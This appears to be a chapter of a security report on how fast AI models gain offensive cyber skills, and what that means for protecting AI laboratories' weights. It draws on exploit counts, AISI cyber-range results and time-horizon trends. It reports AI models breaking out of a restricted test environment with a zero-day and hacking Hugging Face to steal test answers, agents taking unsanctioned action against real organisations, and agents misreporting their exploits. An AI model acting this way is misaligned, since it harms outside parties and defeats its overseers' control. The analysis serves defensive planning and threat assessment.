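Testing a model on flaws that have already been repaired can't show whether it can discover new ones. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest let an outsider crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. Anthropic searched OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other flaws. The run that found the oldest flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

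Mythos Preview improved most on its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in building exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. These exploits worked against the engine alone, which has fewer defences than the full browser.

Mythos Preview also found flaws that it could not exploit, so counts of flaws found overstate what an attacker could do with them. In FFmpeg, a video program that fuzzers and human reviewers had examined for years, it found a 16-year-old flaw that lets an attacker write a few bytes where they don't belong. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build an exploit from it. The model found another flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart. A malicious customer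 could use this flaw to write into the host machine's memory, but the model failed to build a working exploit.

Outsiders could not check most of these findings when Anthropic published them, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it already had them, and promised to release the documents after the repairs. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. The contracts' flaws became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in all 12 in simulation, given eight tries at each, though 12 contracts are a small sample.

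### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux kernel

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. In mid-October, OpenAI staff had run the model on the newest Linux kernel to look for flaws that give an ordinary user full control of a machine (privilege escalation). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives most of the results, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives how many were new.

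| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code worth searching | About 7 percent of the kernel, the security-relevant parts that an ordinary user can reach |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308, within 12 hours |
| Flaws that agents reproduced | 1,724, in 30 hours |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Separate flaws exploited | 948 |
| Previously unknown flaws among the 948 | 588 |

The exploits worked on machines with standard Linux protections switched on. The agents used ten techniques that neither OpenAI's researchers nor the outside kernel experts they consulted had seen before.

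A quarter of the suspected flaws failed to reproduce. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* attributes only 3 percent of these failures to wrong analysis by the model. The agents' reports of success also needed checking. In an early run they claimed 200 exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had gained control through a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use. Those 20 still worked, so the mistake would matter more to someone repairing flaws than to an attacker.

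OpenAI chose the test, ran it and used the results to promote a product. TechRadar thought the report read like marketing. Outside verification has been limited, but Mozilla rated 81 flaws that the model found in Firefox as high severity and has released fixes. Linux maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 kernel flaws by the time OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis. The exact total is OpenAI's own claim, but even if only one in ten of the 588 new flaws were real, OpenAI would still have found almost 60 zero-days in a single program.

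The same kind of search produced far fewer exploits a few months earlier. Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the project, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 in July for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit. OpenAI may have improved its procedure as well as its model, and either improvement would be available to the next user.

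### Software without source code

Linux, Firefox, OpenBSD and V8 are open source, so the models could read the code. A laboratory also relies on products whose makers release only the compiled machine code. Working out what such a program does is called reverse engineering, and it is slow work that takes specialised skill.

OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, which measures reverse engineering without access to the source code. The model solved 88.0 percent of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Understanding a program is only the first step in attacking it, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a case in which the model went further. Astra reverse-engineered parts of an up-to-date mobile device and found a flaw that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

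That is one flaw of modest severity, and nobody has published a count for closed software comparable to the Linux figures. The evidence that AI makes such flaws easy to find is therefore much weaker for closed software. Keeping source code private still gives some protection, but a laboratory should expect that protection to weaken as models improve at reverse engineering.

### Cheaper zero-days

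In RAND's framework, a steady supply of zero-days is a mark of capable states, and the cheapest sell for $10,000. OpenAI's October run cost about $2,060 for each previously unknown flaw exploited. At that price, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for four such flaws.

The comparison overstates the attacker's advantage in several ways. The price excludes the cost of the staff who built the system and checked its results, and it is an average over a very large search. Privilege escalation also requires a foothold on the machine, so these exploits are worth less than the most expensive ones on the market, which can break in from outside. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, and the public version of Astra refuses to build exploits. An outsider would need to get around those restrictions, steal the weights or wait for an open-weight model that is good enough.

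An intruder who already has a foothold at a laboratory is in a stronger position. According to Enter.co, OpenAI's researchers concluded that planners should treat an ordinary user account on a machine without the latest patches as equivalent to full control if the attacker has resources. The SL3 arrangement lets staff run their own code next to the weights under an output limit. If software on the same machine enforces that limit, a user who takes control of the machine can remove it. An operating system exploit alone would not lift SL4's hardware cap.

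Cheap discovery also makes a stock of zero-days harder to keep. The five-year median in RAND's 2017 study predates such searches. Of the 948 flaws that OpenAI exploited, 360 were already known, some perhaps from its own earlier runs. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote in April 2026 that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that an AI model had found. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* quotes him as seeing little point in embargoing such flaws, which means keeping them secret while developers prepare a patch. An attacker who can find zero-days cheaply would probably use them sooner.

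### From patch to exploit

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In open-source software, anyone can compare the code before and after a change as soon as the developers publish it. In May 2026, several Linux developers were keeping a serious flaw called Dirty Frag secret until May 12. On May 7, a developer who didn't know about the embargo published a closely related flaw, which they had found without AI by reading a change in the kernel's public code. The discoverer of Dirty Frag then disclosed it early, before all the patches were ready.

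ExploitBench starts with the patch, so it measures how quickly a model can do similar work. Mythos Preview got beyond V8's sandbox in 41 of its 123 runs, taking about two hours on average. Full code execution took longer and typically came between turns 110 and 200 of the 300 allowed. On one flaw, where Mythos Preview succeeded in all three attempts, the median cost was $43.

An attacker with such a model could therefore have an exploit on the first day and use it for most of a week against a laboratory that met the seven-day SL3 deadline for critical updates. The attacker can also choose among patches. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44 percent. If that rate held for other software and success on each flaw were independent, three critical patches in a month would give an attacker an 82 percent chance of at least one working exploit. The V8 sandbox is a strong defence,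 so the rate could be higher for other software, though the victim's other defences would still stop some attacks.

Public disclosures of software flaws have also increased. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Enter.co. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* reports a similar rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploit. These counts do not show how much of the growth is due to AI, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that AI tools had "almost certainly" increased the discovery of zero-days.

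In Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, OpenAI predicts that within a few years frontier models will probably be able to find whatever flaws a program has, and that weaker models may be able to build exploits once those flaws are disclosed. The restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber would not stop an attacker who used a weaker model this way.

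## Autonomous intrusion into computer networks

An intruder who breaks into a laboratory's network must still complete a series of further steps before reaching anything valuable, such as the model weights. To replace the skilled people who carry out such attacks, AI models must manage the whole sequence. Before April 2026, no model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested could do so, even in a simulation with nobody defending the network.

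### Why a long attack is hard to automate

Each step of a break-in depends on earlier ones. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the intruder completes each one 95 percent of the time. If one failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 is 0.95³², or about 19 percent. At 99 percent per step, it is about 72 percent. Small gains in reliability therefore make a large difference over a long attack, which is one reason models can seem to become good at such attacks suddenly.

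Recovering from failure helps even more. If the intruder can retry a failed step once, with the same chance of success, the 95 percent per step becomes 99.75 percent, and the chance of finishing rises from 19 percent to 92 percent. But the intruder has to notice that the step failed and understand why. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models on complete attack scenarios because the company had often seen models do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, and then fail when they had to put the tasks in order, choose between branches of an operation or fix errors that their own actions had caused.

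A long attack also produces more text than a model can take into account at once, including commands, error messages and lists of machines. The software that runs the model handles this through compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. If the summary leaves out a password found earlier, the model may be unable to get into a later machine. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (about 75 million words) for a single run, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In a run of that length, summaries have to replace much of the record.

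### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Most early tests of hacking skill were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the contestant exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. They are easy to mark, but each tests only a few skills. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that they were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model pursues a given goal alone.

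The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment.

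| Closed model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not solved; 16 steps on average | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the early results, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports those for GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two tests of Mythos Preview, so an outsider who followed only public launches would have missed the change.

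Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. A model that succeeded 45 percent of the time would score three or fewer in about a quarter of such tests and six or more in another quarter. Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had solved it before. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck on that range's ordinary computers, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

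Results also depend on how much computing power the tester pays for. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power they used, with no sign of levelling off. If a tenfold increase in tokens took a model four steps further, another tenfold increase would take it about four more. Each extra step costs more than the last, but an attacker with money can pay for further progress. AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond the limit of 100 million tokens.

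Both ranges are much easier to attack than a well-run network. They have no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. It can try again as often as its budget allows, whereas in a monitored network every failed attempt could alert a defender. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of causing a defender to shut the intruder out, only 19 percent of attempts would finish, even if the intruder never made a mistake. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in such tests. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them.

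### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and announced the results on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has separate domains for the company's offices, systems management and research, each with its own accounts and machines. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity.

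The designers of the earlier ranges planted weaknesses that led to the goal. Zero Energy had no planted route, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route. A model could succeed only by finding mistakes that experienced people had overlooked.

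The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a login. Their goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's main administrator account. The hash would give them control of the domain's Windows systems. They received no further instructions.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |
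| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed attempts | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | | |

An unrelated infrastructure problem had cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Twelve successes in a row are better evidence of reliability than the earlier results, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only a 5 percent chance of achieving them.

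AISI describes the Astra models as doing security research. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and operating system internals, and AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. A model can finish The Last Ones by finding and following a prepared path, whereas on Zero Energy models had to find new flaws and also persist through a long attack.

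This is close to OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI applies that label to a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Diario TI reports that OpenAI places both Astra models at this level.

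### Conditions that made Zero Energy easier

The most important flaw in the test was its builders' error in the router's settings, which let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of the resulting position as "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login. The test is therefore evidence of what the Astra models can do from inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could have got in.

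The mistake does not explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start and still failed every time. Real networks also have misconfigured routers, and specialists who reviewed this one missed the error. AISI plans to fix the error and to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on the range's simulated computers. The group includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in a walled-off part of the machine. This omission may matter more than most because the goal of the test was a login secret. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Diario TI dates the test of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, by which time a laboratory that met RAND's seven-day SL3 deadline would have had two more months of critical fixes.

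No security team watched the network. Software automatically blocked some suspicious activity, but no person or AI system followed up the signs of an attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. Defenders would have had about 15 hours to react to GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and not much more than five to react to its fastest.

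Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra offer some support for caution about evasion. The model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent. On evasion tasks it scored 52 percent, up from 51 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's finding, since Zero Energy was hardened in many ways but had some protections turned off and nobody monitoring it. Irregular's results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time.

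AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Ordinary criminals would have to get round the safeguards in the public versions, so the test shows less about what they could do. The difference matters less for a laboratory's own planning, because a state may have a comparable model of its own, a thief may already have stolen one, and the laboratory itself runs unrestricted versions during testing. The goal AISI set the models was also narrow, since they did not have to stay hidden afterwards or copy a large amount of data out of the network.

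Other conditions made the test harder for the models. AISI gave them no human help, and it thinks a person steering the model, a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. The network was small, with no staff to deceive and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a real company. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks by themselves.

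### How a laboratory's network compares

Zero Energy is laid out broadly like an AI laboratory. Both keep valuable research separate from office computers and depend on a few administrator accounts that can override the separation. An intruder who controls the accounts that manage a laboratory's systems may be able to change who can read the model weights. The range had many of the ordinary protections of RAND's SL2, but it did not test the measures that SL3 adds to keep authorised staff from copying the weights freely.

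A laboratory's weights usually sit on large clusters of Linux servers, often in a cloud provider's data centre, while AISI's range consisted of on-premises Windows domains. AISI notes that a network with no cloud services is unusual today. The skills may carry over, but the test does not show that they do. The Hacker News' *Attacker Uses Suspected AI-Generated PowerShell Script to Map Active Directory* (2026) describes a real cloud intrusion. Investigators at Sygnia, an incident response company, found that an attacker with AI help went from initial access to broad control of a large network in about 72 hours. The attacker apparently wanted to extort money, and used familiar techniques and no zero-days.

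Model weights are also much larger than a password hash, which is a short string of characters that can be copied almost instantly. A one-terabyte weights file takes about two hours and 13 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, or about 13 minutes if the thief first compresses it to a tenth of its size. On an unrestricted connection, the size of the file would give defenders only a little extra time. Under RAND's illustrative SL3 quota, the same theft would take months or years unless the intruder could also defeat the limit. Zero Energy offers no direct evidence about output limits, because the models never had to get past one. It does suggest that a limit is weak if it can be removed from an administrator account that an intruder might take over.

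A laboratory has some weaknesses that the range lacked. It employs people who open messages, reuse passwords and leave old accounts active, and its suppliers have access to some of its systems. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of genuine accounts or attacks on remote-access services. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin after the attacker has gained entry, and the router error let models skip most of that stage in Zero Energy. An attacker could get in using a criminal group's usual methods and leave the rest to a model.

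### Intrusions outside the ranges

Some people doubt that test results predict real attacks. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted one of their arguments: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is reasonable evidence that releasing such a model with safeguards does not immediately cause widespread damage. It is weaker evidence about what the model can do without safeguards, and little evidence about spying, which victims may never notice.

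In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each campaign.

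The model sometimes reported credentials that did not work or labeled public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic based its account on its own records of how the attackers used the model, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for others to check. But if the account is right, the campaign succeeded months before any model could finish The Last Ones alone. A few human decisions can make up for weaknesses that stop a model on a cyber range, so a model's score when working alone probably understates how much it could help a competent team.

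No human attacker directed the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that it had not yet released. Palmer (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* that OpenAI had been testing the models' attack skills in an environment with limited network access. The models used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the open internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials and further zero-days. They took the answers to the test from the company's production database.

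GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to a break-in at a real company but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, possibly because it worked on the range without the unreleased model. OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the attack, so the models that carried it out were not the ones that later solved AISI's range.

The first half of the attack is more worrying for weight security than the second, because the models began inside a laboratory and broke through a barrier meant to restrict their internet access. Laboratories rely on the same general kind of barrier to keep their weights in. Getting a connection to the outside does not mean the models could have sent terabytes through it, and they were looking for test answers, not weights. Still, RAND's definition of an insider, someone who has access to the organisation rather than large resources, now fits some of a laboratory's own software.

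AISI disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

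Unlike the ranges, the Hugging Face intrusion also tested human defenders. Hugging Face noticed the break-in too late to stop the models from taking the test answers. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

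## How fast attack capability grows

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, and OpenAI's next model solved it in every completed run. A laboratory that takes a year or more to improve its security needs to know how quickly such changes come. A single range is a poor guide because it cannot measure further progress once models solve it every time. AISI therefore also tracks the cyber time horizon, which can keep rising from one model to the next.

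### Measuring attack skill in human working time

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of attack task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. AISI adopted the method from METR, a non-profit research organisation that uses it to measure how well models write software.

AISI takes its tasks from what it calls its narrow suite. Each is a self-contained exercise, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the size of the suite as 95 tasks in four grades of difficulty. AISI gets from these tasks to a growth rate in five steps:

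1. It assigns each task a length in expert working time. For more than a third of the tasks, it timed people doing them. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates.
2. Each model attempts the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. AISI works out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. It finds the length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time, which is the model's 80 percent horizon.
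5. It takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. This means it should succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite. Its 50 percent horizon would be longer, because the model can take on harder tasks when half its attempts are allowed to fail. Horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate and token budget.

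The fitted curve has the form H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time in months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d).

### The estimates so far

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both success rates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure, with the 50 percent horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The report treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time.

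In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. If they sped up progress, a trend measured from 2023 would show slower growth than one measured from late 2024.

Two other measurements give similar results. AISI applied its own method to METR's software data and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured a separate cyber horizon using 291 tasks and tests with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50 percent horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early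 2026.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber, 50 percent | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 estimate | To 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber, 50 percent | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber, 80 percent, February 2026 estimate | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, 80 percent, as AISI calculates it | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

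The three organisations used different tasks, so the agreement between their recent figures is good evidence that growth sped up after 2024. It is weaker evidence that any one figure is right, because Lyptus and AISI both follow METR's method and all three tested many of the same models. A flaw in the method would affect all their figures.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either AISI trend predicted. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. In that time, a 16-minute horizon that doubled every 4.7 months would have grown to about 40 minutes, but Mythos Preview completed every task in the suite that takes an expert eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may have been a little below the trend, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster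 trend.

AISI's view had hardened by December, when it announced the Zero Energy results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". According to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI also acknowledged that models had progressed faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year. Press accounts of the announcement give no new doubling time, so the latest measured rate describes models released before April 2026.

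### Why the newest models are off the scale

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit. If a model never fails, its time horizon is longer than the longest task, but the suite can't measure how much longer. Two models that pass every task could therefore differ greatly in ability.

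AISI's time estimates are also least certain for the six long tasks, because it has few human timings for them. If experts needed four hours for a task that AISI lists as eight, the time horizon based on that task would halve. That difference equals one doubling, or 4.7 months of progress.

AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. But every model took the same tasks, so this check can't show whether the tasks are unrepresentative.

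The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find difficult. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. Both models passed nearly all the longest tasks, so the longest tasks aren't necessarily the hardest.

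The 2.5-million-token limit has the largest known effect. AISI keeps it to compare old and new models, and because recent models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Real attackers have no reason to follow it. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit. At that run's price per token, 2.5 million tokens would cost less than $6.

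AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the measured trend probably understates the rate of growth as well as the current level. If the token limit shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the growth rate Lyptus measured, better models would take ten months to produce the same improvement.

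### What a doubling changes

If a model makes fatal mistakes at a steady rate for each hour of expert work that a task contains, each doubling of its horizon raises its chance of completing the task to the square root of what it was. Under this simple assumption, a model with an 80 percent horizon of H hours has a 0.8^(L/H) chance of completing a task of L hours. A doubling of the horizon therefore does not imply twice as many break-ins, or defences that work half as well.

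| 80 percent horizon | Chance of completing a 30-minute task | Chance of completing a 20-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 hours | 95 percent | 11 percent |
| 4 hours | 97 percent | 33 percent |
| 8 hours | 99 percent | 57 percent |
| 16 hours | 99 percent | 76 percent |

Doubling a model's horizon from one hour to two barely affects the short task but makes the long attack about nine times likelier to succeed. Going from two hours to four triples the long attack's chance of success, and going from eight to 16 raises it by only a third. Real models don't make mistakes at a steady rate, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. An attack well beyond a model's horizon can go from nearly impossible to likely within three doublings, which take about 14 months at AISI's February rate.

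The number of actual break-ins also depends on how many people attack, which targets they choose, and what they want. A longer horizon adds little for attackers who already succeed with short, simple intrusions, but it matters more to those who want something deep inside a well-organised network, such as a laboratory's model weights.

Defences don't weaken in proportion to the horizon either. A longer horizon helps an intruder get through a series of software barriers, because each one is another task to finish, but it doesn't let the intruder send data faster than SL4's hardware cap allows. Other measures of skill can also improve much less than the horizon. XBOW, a company that tests organisations' security by attacking them, found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack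 simulations*. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the increase in the horizon.

Nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon would have to be for it to steal a frontier model's weights. Forecasters of software automation face the same difficulty. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what horizon would let an AI company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. It adds that experts disagree strongly about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as AI developers use more computing power and better methods, and that the two assumptions lead to vastly different predictions. The cyber figures have the same weakness, because an exponential and a steeper curve can both fit a few years of data.

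### From test scores to real attacks

AISI doesn't present its curve as a forecast, and it says the horizon does not show how well models would do against defended systems. Its narrow tasks have no defenders, and neither its early ranges nor Zero Energy had a security team. According to Mathur, AISI said in December that a real attacker would still have to get round the model's safeguards and monitoring, obtain initial access, and avoid or outpace anyone watching the network.

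Skill at staying hidden may be growing much more slowly than skill at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, though it improved at other skills. If defenders catch half of the intrusions that would otherwise succeed, a longer horizon cannot raise the success rate above 50 percent. Only better evasion, or attacks that finish before anyone reacts, could do that. Attacks may become fast enough, since GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than its predecessor on Zero Energy.

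Progress also comes in steps. Attackers receive an improvement all at once, when a new model becomes available to them, and their tools may hardly change between releases. A fitted curve spreads that improvement evenly over months. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump, a curve that started from them and rose at the same pace would soon overestimate attack capability.

But jumps make planning harder even if they don't raise the average rate of growth. A laboratory that waits for models to succeed at a long attack before it starts to prepare may see almost no successes for a year and then a success rate above half. The table shows that this can happen even when the horizon grows smoothly.

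The evidence that the tests understate models' capabilities is stronger than the evidence that they overstate them, at least for networks without active defenders. The token limit lowers scores, and AISI's forecasts in 2026 were too low. No comparable series exists for defended networks. AISI announced in May that it was adding active defences to its tests, and those results would be much more direct evidence of whether real attackers are improving at the same pace.

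### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, bases its threat forecasts on what it can learn about real attackers. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published in November, assesses the period to 2028.

A ransomware attack using AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to the annual report, as covered in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. On the British government's scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The report also forecasts that Russia and China will routinely use AI in their cyber operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Richard Horne, who heads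 the NCSC, thinks China is the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

The NCSC thinks hostile groups are more likely to use AI to expand existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that earlier in 2026 the NCSC had already judged that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

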